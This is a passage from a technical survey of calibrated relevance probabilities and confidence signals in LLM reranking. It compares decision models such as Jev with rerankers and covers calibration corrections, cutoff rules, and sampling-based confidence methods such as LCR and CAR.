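Pointwise reranking sorts the candidates by the probability of "yes". Unlike a single confidence for the whole list, this probability can differ between two passages for the same query, so it can change their order.

### Models sold for their probabilities

In mid-September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text. A program sends Jev data and one or more questions, and Jev returns the probability of "yes", a probability for each of several options, or a probability for each level of a rating scale. TypeSafe calls this a System One model, after Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking, but many researchers call it a decision model.

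TypeSafe promises calibrated probabilities, which it attributes to an unpublished training method, reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which strictly describes discrimination rather than calibration.

Competitors followed within weeks. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, list products from Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI.

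Outside ranking, Jev's calibration varies with the task. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) ran it on 37 datasets in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. On eight sets of single yes-or-no questions, its average probability of "yes" was 0.465, slightly below the true share of "yes" answers, 0.518. When they asked many questions about one text and the right answer was nearly always "no", the average was 0.209, well above the true share of 0.041. Reranking is more like the second case, because most candidates are irrelevant.

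Deußer and colleagues also gave the same requests to Qwen3.8 27B, an ordinary chat model, and read off its token probabilities. Its average ECE was 0.075, against 0.074 for Jev, although Jev had the better task score on 27 of the 37 datasets. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports that Jev's probabilities were close to the observed frequencies on examination questions but too high on diagnostic cases. In that study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol stated its confidence directly, and every answer it rated 0.90 or higher was right. Stated confidence can therefore work well in a current model, at least on questions with one correct answer.

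### When nearly every passage gets a "yes"

Dinzinger and colleagues tested in October 2026 whether training a model for decisions makes it a better reranker. For each of six Qwen models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, they compared the untuned chat model, one or more versions that others had trained for decisions, and one or more trained for reranking. Every version reranked BM25's top 100 documents for ten collections, five from the TREC Deep Learning tracks of 2019 to 2023 and five from BEIR. The untuned and decision models got the question "Does document {doc} answer the query?"

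Results for the untuned models show how much the usefulness of the probability of "yes" depends on the model. In the table below, nDCG@10 is averaged over all ten collections. The other columns use only the TREC queries, for which assessors also judged many irrelevant passages. The last column gives the average error from estimating a query's number of relevant passages as the sum of its probabilities.

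| Untuned model | nDCG@10 | ECE | Passages kept at 0.5, of 100 | Error of the estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.266 | 0.750 | 100.0 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.339 | 0.617 | 88.8 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.524 | 0.181 | 27.1 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.511 | 0.231 | 22.9 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.531 | 0.165 | 24.4 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.564 | 0.117 | 16.0 | 5.8 |

BM25's order scores 0.432, so sorting by the probabilities from Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model, makes the results much worse. That model's Brier score is 0.750, the same as its ECE. If a model gave every passage a probability of exactly 1, both would equal the share of irrelevant passages. The match therefore suggests that about a quarter of the judged passages are relevant and that Qwen3 0.6B gives nearly all the judged passages a probability close to 1.

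The tiny differences that remain carry some information about relevance. On the 2019 queries the model reaches an nDCG@10 of 0.433, while a random order would score about 0.2 at most. Some of that gap may come from BM25's own order, if tied passages kept it. But BM25 alone scores 0.506. Rounding the probabilities to one decimal would have tied almost all the passages and left them close to BM25's better order.

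Qwen3.8 27B was asked the same question and was not trained for ranking, yet its probabilities are informative. Ranking by them clearly improves on BM25, and a cutoff of 0.5 keeps 16 passages. Its estimates of the number of relevant passages are the best in the study. Size does not fully explain the improvement down the table, since the newer 4B model does better than the older 8B model on ranking and ECE.

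Even when a model writes nearly the same answer for every candidate, the probabilities behind those answers can differ. Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, repeated the earlier experiments with graded relevance labels on FLAN-UL2, an open model from 2023. On TREC-COVID, a collection of research papers on the pandemic, the model wrote the lowest label for 4,793 of 5,000 candidates. With three labels to choose from, sorting by the written label and leaving ties in BM25's order gave an nDCG@10 of 0.649. Sorting by the expected relevance, computed from the probabilities of the same three labels, gave 0.771.

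### Training for decisions and training for ranking

The open decision models in the comparison are Kev, which the developer Jared Palmer built to imitate Jev, and Cloudflare's Clef and Clef-Flash. The rerankers are Qwen3-Reranker, Prism and two that Dinzinger and colleagues trained. Each row below shows, for one Qwen model, the decision model and the reranker with the highest nDCG@10.

| Qwen model | nDCG@10, untuned | nDCG@10, decision model | nDCG@10, reranker | ECE, decision model | ECE, reranker |
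|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.561 | 0.503 | 0.511 |
| 0.8B | 0.339 | 0.342 | 0.571 | 0.336 | 0.243 |
| 4B | 0.524 | 0.499 | 0.587 | 0.132 | 0.218 |
| 8B | 0.511 | 0.517 | 0.594 | 0.154 | 0.257 |
| 9B | 0.531 | 0.538 | 0.594 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| 27B | 0.564 | 0.601 | 0.596 | 0.076 | 0.110 |

For models up to 9B, decision training hardly changes the ranking, while reranker training improves it on every model. The rerankers also rank better on three collections that none of the training data covered, so their advantage doesn't come from having seen similar queries. At 27B, the two kinds of training work equally well. Besides using a larger model, Palmer trained Kev 27B differently from the smaller Kevs, retraining all its weights instead of adding a small set of new ones, starting from the chat model and using longer inputs. The study doesn't show which of these differences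 mattered, but size alone doesn't explain Kev 27B's result, because Clef, built on the same 27B model, ranks no better than the untuned version.

Jev itself scores 0.591, about as well as the 8B and 9B rerankers. Its supplier discloses neither its size nor its architecture, so outsiders can't tell how much of this score comes from the decision training. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (Fernandes and Pereira, 2026) found that reranking BM25's top 1,000 web passages with Jev raised nDCG@10 from 0.333 to 0.633. But a gain over BM25 does not show that a decision model beats a dedicated reranker, and *Can System-1-Style Decision Models Replace Dedicated Rerankers in RAG?* (2026) concludes that tuning an existing reranker is more worthwhile than replacing it.

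Decision training improves calibration on all six models, but it isn't the only way to do so. Dinzinger and colleagues used 100,000 queries from MS MARCO to train the 9B reranker with an ECE of 0.111. Their loss rewards ranking the relevant passage above 15 irrelevant ones, and it also rewards a correct yes or no for each passage separately. The ranking part alone wouldn't determine the level of the scores, but the yes-or-no part does.

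### One sentence of the question

The wording of the question affects calibration far more than order. Dinzinger and colleagues repeated all their runs with a question from an earlier test of Jev. The question asks whether the document is relevant and adds, "Relevant means it answers the query or contains information that directly addresses it."

| Model | ECE, "answers the query" | ECE, "relevant" | nDCG@10, "answers the query" | nDCG@10, "relevant" |
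|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.075 | 0.224 | 0.591 | 0.605 |
| Kev 27B | 0.076 | 0.156 | 0.601 | 0.611 |
| Clef-Flash 9B | 0.112 | 0.140 | 0.518 | 0.528 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, untuned | 0.117 | 0.166 | 0.564 | 0.574 |
| Qwen3 8B, untuned | 0.231 | 0.383 | 0.511 | 0.533 |

The TREC assessors gave grade 1 to passages that are on topic but don't answer the query, and the calibration test counts these as irrelevant. The looser question makes a "yes" more likely for many of them. If their probabilities of "yes" rise together but stay below those of the passages that do answer the query, the order stays the same but calibration gets worse.

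The looser question gives a slightly better ranking for all five models, perhaps because some BEIR queries aren't questions. SciFact's queries, for example, are scientific claims, which a paper can support or refute but not answer. So the best wording for sorting may not be the best one for a cutoff.

The number of passages in the input also affects calibration and ranking. The last table's figures for Jev, Kev and Clef-Flash come from the joint mode, where the input contains all 100 candidates. With one passage at a time, Jev's ECE was 0.125 for the stricter question and 0.260 for the looser one. Including the other candidates may help a model set a threshold for relevance, but it can also worsen the ranking. Kev 8B was better calibrated in the joint mode (an ECE of 0.113 against 0.154) but ranked the TREC passages worse (0.493 against 0.538).

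### Keeping and counting passages

A cutoff depends on the level of the probabilities, so calibration should help there. Dinzinger and colleagues kept every passage with a probability of at least 0.5 and computed the F1 of the kept set, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of kept passages that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant passages that are kept).

The reranker with the better order still had the higher F1 on every model up to 9B. At 4B, the reranker Prism had an F1 of 0.510 and Kev 0.426, although Kev was better calibrated. Kev scored lower mainly because it ranked too many irrelevant passages above relevant ones. The best possible cutoff for each collection would have raised Kev's F1 by only 0.014.

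At 27B, the two kinds of training rank equally well, but the better calibrated Kev had an F1 of 0.572, compared with 0.483 for the reranker. The reranker's probabilities were too low, and it kept only 7.9 passages per query.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that 0.5 is a good cutoff either. At that cutoff, the team's own 9B reranker, with an ECE of 0.111, had an F1 of 0.466, while Prism 9B had a higher F1 of 0.507 despite its worse ECE of 0.242. A better cutoff for each collection would have raised their F1 scores to 0.530 and 0.547, respectively. ECE averages over all judged passages, most of which are irrelevant and easy to reject, while F1 depends heavily on the passages near the cutoff.

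Summing the probabilities to estimate how many passages are relevant isolates calibration better, because the order of the passages doesn't affect the sum. Always guessing the collection's median is off by 8.6 passages on average. The untuned Qwen3.8 27B is off by 5.8, Kev 27B by 6.0 and Jev by 6.3. With the looser question, the untuned model's error rises to 8.9, so a one-sentence difference in the prompt is enough to make its estimates worse than always guessing the median.

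### Correcting the level afterwards

If the order is good and only the level is wrong, labelled examples can supply a correction. The two most common methods both work on the logit of the probability, $x=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 for a probability of 0.5, positive above it and negative below. Temperature scaling divides the logit by one number $T$. Platt scaling multiplies it by a slope $a$ and adds a constant $b$:

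$$p'_{\text{temperature}}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{x}{T}\right),\qquad p'_{\text{Platt}}=\sigma(ax+b)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns a logit back into a probability. With $T=2$, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75, 0.1 becomes 0.25 and 0.5 stays the same. Temperature scaling can soften extreme values, but it never moves a passage across a cutoff of 0.5. With $a=0.5$ and $b=-0.4$, Platt scaling turns 0.9 into 0.67 and 0.5 into 0.40, so it can also correct a model whose probabilities are too high throughout. Neither method changes the order of the passages as long as $T$ and $a$ are positive.

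Dinzinger and colleagues fitted both corrections for the rerankers they tested on 1,000 queries from MS MARCO. Temperature scaling helped the worst calibrated ones, such as Qwen3-Reranker 0.6B, whose ECE fell from 0.511 to 0.326, but made little difference to most of the others. Platt scaling made results much worse, lowering the F1 of Prism 4B at a cutoff of 0.5 from 0.510 to 0.057 and raising the ECE of the team's own 9B reranker from 0.111 to 0.231.

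The cause is the share of relevant passages. MS MARCO has about one labelled relevant passage per query, and the TREC queries have many. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. If $e$ is the evidence a model finds in a passage and $\pi$ the share of relevant passages, then

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{relevant}\mid e)=\ln\frac{P(e\mid\text{relevant})}{P(e\mid\text{irrelevant})}+\text{logit}\,\pi$$

Suppose one in 100 passages is relevant in the data used for the correction, and one in four in the test data. The logits of these shares are −4.60 and −1.10, so the correction makes every passage's logit 3.5 too low. A passage that should get a probability of 0.9 in the test, or a logit of 2.2, instead gets a logit of −1.3, or a probability of 0.21. Only a passage that should get at least 0.97 would pass a cutoff of 0.5.

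After Platt scaling, all ten rerankers had an ECE between 0.226 and 0.238. A model that gave every passage a probability of 0 would have an ECE of about 0.25, the share of relevant passages. The scaling had made the rerankers almost identical in calibration, with uniformly low confidence instead of high.

### A correction that did transfer

In November 2026, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues reported worse calibration for Jev and much better results from Platt scaling. They showed Jev one passage per request and asked it the question that the TREC assessors had answered, with the official definitions of the four grades. They used the sum of the probabilities for the top two grades as the probability of relevance.

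Only 66% of the 2,021 passages to which Jev gave a probability above 0.9 were relevant. Jev also returned exactly 0 or 1 for 1,006 of the 2,786 judged query-passage pairs, and 158 of these were wrong. Such errors greatly increase log loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the true outcome. The loss is infinite when $p$ is 0, so the researchers replaced 0 with one in a million, which gives a loss of 13.8 for each such mistake. The 158 wrong pairs account for 0.78 of Jev's average loss of 1.315.

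They then fitted the slope and the constant on 2,257 judged pairs from the 2019 queries. They applied both values unchanged to the 2021 queries, for which TREC used a new and larger passage collection. pplx-decider is Perplexity's open decision model, and MiniLM is a small conventional reranker.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
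| pplx-decider 27B | 0.212 | 0.094 | 0.192 | 0.144 | 0.878 |
| Jev | 0.211 | 0.100 | 0.213 | 0.147 | 0.861 |
| Clef-Flash 9B | 0.212 | 0.115 | 0.202 | 0.172 | 0.836 |
| FLAN-UL2 | 0.248 | 0.124 | 0.237 | 0.171 | 0.831 |
| MiniLM | 0.503 | 0.108 | 0.476 | 0.188 | 0.766 |

MiniLM is far worse calibrated than the others before the correction and about equally well calibrated after it. The correction cannot change the AUROC, and the corrected Brier scores follow the AUROC closely. Jev's remaining advantage over MiniLM is therefore that it better distinguishes relevant passages from irrelevant ones, which its supplier doesn't mention when promising calibration.

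The correction also removed most of the effect of wording. Zhuang, Ma and colleagues asked Jev eight versions of the question, and its uncorrected Brier score on the 2021 pairs ranged from 0.196 to 0.322. After each version was corrected separately, none scored more than 0.009 worse than the assessors' question. This suggests that changing the wording mostly shifts the overall level of the probabilities.

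### How the two results fit together

The two teams asked Jev different questions in different ways, which can explain why its ECE was 0.075 in one paper and 0.211 in the other. In the tests of Dinzinger and colleagues, Jev's ECE ranged from 0.075 to 0.260 depending only on the wording and on whether it saw one passage or all of them, and 0.211 falls inside this range. The year of the queries matters less, since the ECE with the assessors' question was 0.198 on the 2020 queries.

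Surprisingly, the assessors' own question did not produce the best calibration, although it matches the labels more exactly than "Does document {doc} answer the query?" does. This may be because the second-highest grade covers passages with "some answer", even an unclear one, and a lenient reader can find some answer in almost any passage on the topic. Language models that grade relevance for search evaluations are often too lenient in the same way.

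The choice of question and input seems to have improved Jev's Brier score about as much as the correction did, without the 2,257 labels the correction used. When Jev was given the short question and all candidates together, its uncorrected Brier score averaged 0.127 over the five TREC years. With the assessors' question and one passage at a time, it was 0.185 on the 2020 queries and 0.213 on the 2021 queries, and the correction lowered these to 0.123 and 0.147. This comparison is across two papers with somewhat different sets of passages, and neither team ran the other's set-up.

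Platt scaling gave opposite results because the labels differed. Zhuang, Ma and colleagues fitted the correction on passages that TREC assessors had graded by the same definitions as the test passages, and they left out unjudged passages. Relevance was therefore defined similarly in their training and test data, and the share of relevant passages was probably similar too. In MS MARCO, most relevant passages have no label, so the correction fitted on it was trained to treat them as irrelevant.

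Their own results on four BEIR collections show the same limit. The 2019 correction raised Jev's average ECE from 0.175 to 0.206 and its Brier score from 0.197 to 0.214. The worst case was TREC-COVID, whose queries have hundreds of relevant documents each, so lowering the probabilities was probably a mistake there. The log loss still fell on every collection, from 1.044 to 0.654 on average, because the correction replaced Jev's exact zeros and ones with less extreme probabilities.

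Correcting a model's confidence may not take thousands of labels if they come from the right task. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, fitted a single temperature on 50 labelled messages and cut Jev's calibration error by a third. That task was sorting messages into 77 categories, though, and 50 labelled passages might include only a few relevant ones.

### A cutoff for each query

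A fixed cutoff treats all queries alike, but the best number of passages to keep varies with the query. Zhuang, Ma and colleagues choose it from the probabilities themselves. If $p_i$ is the probability that the passage in place $i$ is relevant, the expected number of relevant passages among the first $k$ is the sum of their probabilities, and the sum over all candidates estimates how many there are to find. With $n$ candidates, putting both into the formula for F1 gives the expected F1 for keeping $k$ passages, and the rule picks the $k$ with the highest value:

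$$\hat F(k)=\frac{2\,(p_1+\ldots+p_k)}{k+\hat R},\qquad \hat R=p_1+\ldots+p_n$$

Suppose passages C, E, A, B and D, in that order, have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 2. Keeping one passage gives an expected F1 of 1.8/3 = 0.60, keeping two gives 3.4/4 = 0.85 and keeping three gives 3.6/5 = 0.72, so the rule keeps C and E. If the model overestimates the probabilities as 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50, expected F1 rises with each added passage, reaching 0.84 at five, and the rule keeps them all.

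The rule is useless when confidence is uniform. If all $n$ passages have the same probability $p$, the expression becomes $2kp/(k+np)$, which grows with every passage added, so the rule keeps the whole list whether $p$ is 0.95 or 0.05.

On the 2021 queries, the rule clearly outperformed keeping a fixed number of passages. These F1 values exclude unjudged passages, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones at the 0.5 cutoff. bge-reranker-v2-m3 is a conventional reranker.

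| Way of cutting the list | Jev | pplx-decider | bge-reranker-v2-m3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 passages | 0.506 | 0.503 | 0.443 |
| First 20 passages | 0.544 | 0.552 | 0.511 |
| Probability cutoff, tuned on 2019 | 0.630 | 0.643 | 0.557 |
| Expected F1, uncorrected probabilities | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.549 |
| Expected F1, corrected probabilities | 0.638 | 0.658 | 0.566 |
| Best possible cut for each query | 0.778 | 0.790 | 0.743 |

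Most of the gain over the first ten passages comes without any correction. Jev's uncorrected probabilities give 0.618, and the correction adds only 0.020, by reducing the average number of passages kept from 28.6 to 26.1. A single tuned cutoff for all queries does nearly as well as the rule, and it does better for two of the seven models, MiniLM and monoT5. Both methods need labels from a similar task, the rule for its correction and the cutoff for its tuning. The rule's advantage is that one correction can serve several purposes, while a cutoff has to be tuned separately for each.

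### Probabilities that are too sharp

OpenAI's decision model, gpt-6-luna, has the opposite fault to a uniform "yes". On 7 October 2026, while the service was still in beta, hev mind's *OpenAI makes four* (2026) reported testing it on BM25's top 30 documents for three BEIR collections: SciFact, NFCorpus and a sample of the finance collection FiQA. With all 30 documents in one request and a yes-or-no question about each, the model's average nDCG@10 was 0.450, compared with 0.404 for BM25's order and 0.501 for Jev.

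The probabilities looked well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.026 on SciFact, but that low score is weak evidence that the model finds the relevant documents. SciFact has only about 1.1 relevant documents per query, so at most 4% of the candidates can be relevant, and a model that gave every document a probability of 0 would also have a Brier score of 0.04 or less.

The author then dropped all documents with a probability below 0.1, a cutoff at which Jev had lost almost nothing in an earlier test. With gpt-6-luna, this cutoff left only 5.7% of SciFact's candidates, fewer than two per query, and removed 26% of the relevant documents in the shortlist. If a system passes only the remaining documents to another model, that model can't recover the ones that were dropped.

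A lower cutoff might recover some of them. Temperature scaling with $T=2$ would have the same effect as lowering the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.012. For example, it would raise a probability of 0.02 to 0.125. But no correction can separate documents that all have a probability of exactly 0. The service does return such values, as when Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, asked it whether a photo contained any mammals and got 0.0.

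Rounding also affects sorting. Jev returns probabilities rounded to two decimals, which leaves many documents tied. In the BEIR tests of Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, giving Jev three relevance levels instead of two lowered its average nDCG@10 by 0.008 when ties kept BM25's order and raised it by 0.011 when ties were broken at random.

On SciFact, gpt-6-luna ranked documents much better when hev mind asked it which document in the whole list to choose, and sorted by the probability of each option, than when it was asked a separate yes-or-no question about each document. The nDCG@10 was 0.751 with the single question and 0.681 with the separate ones, which hardly improved on BM25's 0.667. But the probabilities from the single question add up to 1 over the list, so each document's probability depends on the other documents. Two equally good documents get at most 0.5 each and ten get at most 0.1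 each, so a cutoff would drop more relevant documents the more of them there are.

Asking about the whole list also makes the input order matter. In hev mind's *Jev has company* (2026), reversing the candidates changed the top document on 3 of 20 SciFact queries for pplx-decider and on all 20 for Clef-Flash. Clef-Flash's average nDCG@10 was 0.498 with one document per request and 0.329, well below BM25, when it chose from the list.

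The weak result for gpt-6-luna doesn't mean its probabilities are poor in general. When Husain and Saha used six decision models to find failures in 100 logs of an apartment-leasing agent, OpenAI's model was the best at separating the failures from the rest. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced general availability on 22 October, two weeks after the reranking test, and the released version may behave differently from the beta.

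## Confidence from repeated answers and internal signals as an input to ranking

The probability of "yes" comes from asking the model whether a passage is relevant. A system can also have the model answer the query with the passage in the prompt and measure its confidence in the answer. A passage that contains the answer should raise that confidence more than one that only shares words with the query.

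### Scoring a document by the answers it produces

Song, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Confidence Reranker*, build a reranker on this idea that needs only the model's text output. For each of the top ten documents, the model answers the query ten times at a temperature of 1. The same model then groups the answers by meaning. It compares each new answer with one answer from every existing group, and the new answer joins a group if each of the two implies the other. For an input $x$ with $K$ answers in groups $s_1,\dots,s_M$, the confidence is the share of the largest group:

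$$C(x)=\max_{m}\frac{|s_m|}{K}$$

Agreement between sampled rankings gives one confidence value for the whole list, but confidence measured for each document can differ between documents for the same query, so it can change their order.

Ten answers allow only ten confidence values, and the algorithm (LCR) groups these into three tiers. Documents with values at or above an upper threshold go into the top tier, those at or below a lower threshold go into the bottom tier, and the rest go into the middle tier. Documents keep their earlier order within each tier. The model also answers the query ten times without any document, and if its confidence then reaches a third threshold, LCR leaves the whole ranking unchanged.

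In the earlier example with passages A to E, C and E are relevant. Suppose the confidence is 0.5 without a passage, 0.6 with A, 0.3 with B, 1.0 with C, 0.2 with D and 0.9 with E. Thresholds of 0.9 and 0.3 put C and E in the top tier, A in the middle tier, and B and D in the bottom tier. The new order is C, E, A, B, D, which raises nDCG from 0.544 to 1.

The gains in practice are much smaller. The table shows nDCG@5 for BM25's top ten documents, averaged over six BEIR collections and over the TREC queries of 2019 and 2020. Qwen2.5 7B is both the answering model and the yes-or-no and listwise reranker. RankT5 is a smaller model trained for ranking.

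| Ranking | BEIR, before | BEIR, after LCR | TREC, before | TREC, after LCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.239 | 0.246 | 0.517 | 0.527 |
| Yes-or-no | 0.174 | 0.210 | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Listwise | 0.239 | 0.246 | 0.517 | 0.527 |
| RankT5 | 0.296 | 0.299 | 0.631 | 0.631 |

The largest gain is 20.6%, for the yes-or-no reranker on BEIR, but that reranker still scores below BM25 alone. The listwise reranker scores almost exactly the same as BM25, so Qwen probably usually returned the passages in their input order. On TREC, a single yes-or-no call per document improves BM25's ranking far more than ten sampled answers do.

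Song and colleagues report LCR's best results after tuning all three thresholds. A query threshold of 0 always leaves the ranking unchanged, so the best setting cannot score below the original ranking, even if the confidence is pure noise. The tuning therefore guarantees the result they stress, that LCR never made a ranking worse.

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a revised version of the algorithm more fairly in *CAR*, a follow-up with the same lead author. They chose the thresholds on a tenth of the queries and tested them on the rest, over ten random splits. Across three collections and seven rankings of BM25's results, average nDCG@5 rose in 12 of the 21 cases and stayed the same in the other nine.

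The average relative gain was 5.5%, but most of it came from the yes-or-no reranker, whose nDCG@5 rose from 0.135 to 0.174, still below the 0.302 that BM25 reached alone. Without that reranker, the average gain would be about 1.5%, and the three trained rerankers gained 0.1% at most. So the signal carries some information, but it adds very little to a ranking that is already good.

### An easy query and a misleading document

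Suppose the query asks for the capital of France. The model answers "Paris" ten times without a document and ten times with each of the five passages, relevant or not. All five passages get a confidence of 1 and land in the top tier, so the method keeps the first-stage order. It can't improve on that order because the confidence comes from what the model learned in training.

Nearly uniform confidence can do more damage. Suppose that C, a relevant passage, also describes the city's history, and that two of the ten answers mention this history and are grouped separately. C's confidence drops to 0.8, below the upper threshold of 0.9, and C falls behind all four other passages. The query threshold is meant for such cases, and LCR would leave the ranking alone because the model was already sure without a passage.

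The main evidence for LCR is that, on most of the six collections examined, document-query pairs with higher confidence were more often relevant. These figures pool all queries, so part of the pattern could come from differences between queries, such as how easy they are, which don't help rank the documents for any one query.

CAR keeps the query threshold and scores each document by how much it changes the confidence:

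$$\Delta(q,d)=C(q,d)-C(q)$$

CAR moves a document up if $\Delta$ is at least a margin $m$, and down if $\Delta$ is $-m$ or lower. For a given query, the confidence without a document, $C(q)$, is the same for every document, so subtracting it does not change their order, as *LODESTAR* (Hsu, Ko and colleagues, 2026) points out for a similar method. In CAR, subtracting it only shifts the confidence a document needs to move up or down. With a margin of 0.3 and a $C(q)$ of 0.5, a document needs a confidence of 0.8 to move up. If $C(q)$ is 0.8, no document can move up.

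The model's confidence without a document is also a questionable baseline. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from search results. They gave Llama 2 and Mistral deliberately irrelevant documents for questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions. Average uncertainty fell for both models on all seven measures. CAR might therefore treat an irrelevant document as helpful.

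A misleading document is harder to deal with. Suppose B states a wrong answer to the query and the model repeats that answer all ten times. B's confidence rises from 0.3 to 1, which puts B in the top tier with C and E. Since B came before both in the first search, the order becomes B, C, E, A, D. The nDCG is 0.693 instead of 1, and a system that answers from the first passage alone now gives the wrong answer.

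The outcome is better in LCR's illustration, where a document naming Elon Musk as US president splits the model's answers. The largest group shrinks from three of five answers to two, so LCR marks the document as harmful. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, report the opposite for almost the same question. When they told Qwen2.5 7B that an invented Oliver Trump had won the 2024 election, the model named him as president, with higher token scores than for the answer it gave without the false claim.

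They also tested three models on 3,000 questions whose supporting passages they had rewritten to contain plausible errors. For many questions, nearly all 15 sampled answers were then wrong. When a model had mostly answered correctly without a passage but answered incorrectly because of the false one, its uncertainty stayed low.

Hsu and colleagues measured how often a system chooses an answer from a misleading passage when it has several passages for the same question. Llama 3.1 8B answered each of 5,008 questions ten times, once from each of the top ten passages. The system kept the answer with the lowest entropy, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on few tokens. The chosen answer came from a misleading passage 30.3% of the time, slightly more often than if the system had picked a passage at random, since an average of 28.9% of the passages were misleading.

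Yet the answers improved, with an average F1 (here a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 0.515, compared with 0.477 for answers from the top-ranked passage. Both results make sense if the model has low confidence when a passage contains no answer, because choosing by confidence would then remove the useless passages but keep the misleading ones along with the good ones.

Ordinary reranking does not remove misleading passages either. Qwen3-Reranker 8B raised their share of the top ten from 28.9% to 35.0%, perhaps because a passage with a wrong answer is usually still on topic. Hsu and colleagues had some success inserting a short fixed text between the passage and the question. They used reinforcement learning to find a text that raises the entropy more for misleading passages than for supporting ones. This text lowered the share of answers from misleading passages to 26.0%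 and raised F1 to 0.534.

A model's own misconceptions can be as stable as errors it picks up from a document. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong, grouping five sampled answers by meaning separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.58. Probes on the model's hidden states reached 0.77 to 0.92, so the hidden states contained information that was missing from the repeated answers.

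### Explanations as input for a trained ranker

LCR and CAR reduce the sampled answers to one number by a fixed rule. *Explain then Rank* (Yu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead passes sampled text to a second model, trained on labelled examples to score it. Llama 2 13B judges whether a document is relevant to a query and explains why. A program goes through up to 20 of these explanations and collects up to 30 sentences, adding each one only if it differs enough from those already collected. The collection stays short when the explanations agree and includes arguments for both sides when they contradict one another.

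BERT, a much smaller language model, then reads the collected sentences without seeing the query or the document, and predicts the relevance grade from 0 to 3. In a second version, Llama has to explain why the document is relevant and, separately, why it isn't. BERT then reads both sets of explanations.

The researchers trained BERT on 97 TREC queries from 2019 and 2020 and tested it on 67 from 2022. The table compares the two versions with a BERT reranker that reads the query and document directly, and with two ways of averaging 20 judgements by Llama. ECE is measured in grade points. The last column averages the ECEs computed separately for the documents of each grade.

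| Method | nDCG@10 | ECE | ECE averaged over grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT reranker, rescaled | 0.494 | 0.125 | 1.141 |
| 20 relevant-or-not judgements, rescaled | 0.473 | 0.145 | 1.165 |
| 20 grades from 0 to 3 | 0.457 | 1.246 | 1.000 |
| Explained judgements | 0.529 | 0.067 | 0.996 |
| Reasons for and against | 0.534 | 0.428 | 0.862 |

Explained judgements improved the ranking and cut the ECE almost in half. Using several explanations gave an nDCG over the full list of 0.815, compared with 0.789 for the single most probable explanation. On NTCIR, a web search collection with only 16 test queries, the explanations again lowered the ECE but did not clearly improve the ranking. The two versions had an nDCG@10 of 0.340 and 0.322, while the average of 20 relevant-or-not judgements reached 0.364.

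Yu and colleagues introduced the last column because ordinary ECE tends to be lower when scores bunch together. About 58% of the TREC documents have grade 0, so a model can get a low ECE without ever giving a high score. The average grade is about 0.68, and a model that gave every document this score would have an ECE of 0 and a grade-averaged ECE of 1.16.

But uniform scores can also do well on the new measure. A model that gave every document 1.5 would be off by 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for the four grades, an average error of 1. The explained judgements are barely better, at 0.996, so their advantage shows up in the ranking and in ordinary ECE. Only the version with reasons for and against does clearly better than every constant score.

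The quality of Llama's judgements limits both versions. nDCG over the full list rose to 0.883 when the researchers used human labels to pick each document's explanation, choosing one that agreed with the label if any of the 20 did.

### Uniformly low confidence

Confidence can also be low and nearly uniform. In the recommendation experiments in *EviRank*, a language model receives a user's earlier choices and ranks 20 candidates, one of which the user chose next. As the model writes the list, the system records the probability of the item it puts in each position. For groceries sold on Amazon, this probability was mostly between 0.05 and 0.15, even when the right item came first, and it hardly differed between positions.

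These low values cause the same problem as a stated 0.95 for every passage. Five passages with a confidence of 0.10 each cannot be sorted by confidence, and a cutoff at 0.5 drops them all, whereas at 0.95 it would keep them all. If C and E have 0.12 and the other three have 0.06, the order is perfect even though every value is low.

*EviRank* treats the low values as a sign of underconfidence, but the evidence only partly supports this. An even split among twenty candidates gives each a probability of just 0.05. The evidence also covers only lists in which the model ranked the right item first. If it did so in a tenth of all lists, a confidence of 0.1 would be perfectly calibrated.

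### Confidence for each position

A single confidence score for a whole list doesn't show where the likely mistakes are. Suppose a reranker's confidence in positions 1 to 5 is 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.45 for one list, and the same values in reverse for another. The average is 0.75 for both, even though the doubtful items are at the bottom of the first list, where few users look, and at the top of the second. Weighting each position as in nDCG changes the averages to 0.81 for the first list and 0.68 for the second.

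*EviRank* therefore computes a confidence for each position $p$ from three internal signals:

$$e^{\text{sem}}_p=\max\bigl(\text{sim}(h_p,c)-\text{sim}(h_{p+1},c),\,0\bigr)$$

$$e^{\text{att}}_p=1-\frac{H_p}{\log_2 L},\qquad e^{\text{out}}_p=|\hat p_p-\hat p_{p+1}|$$

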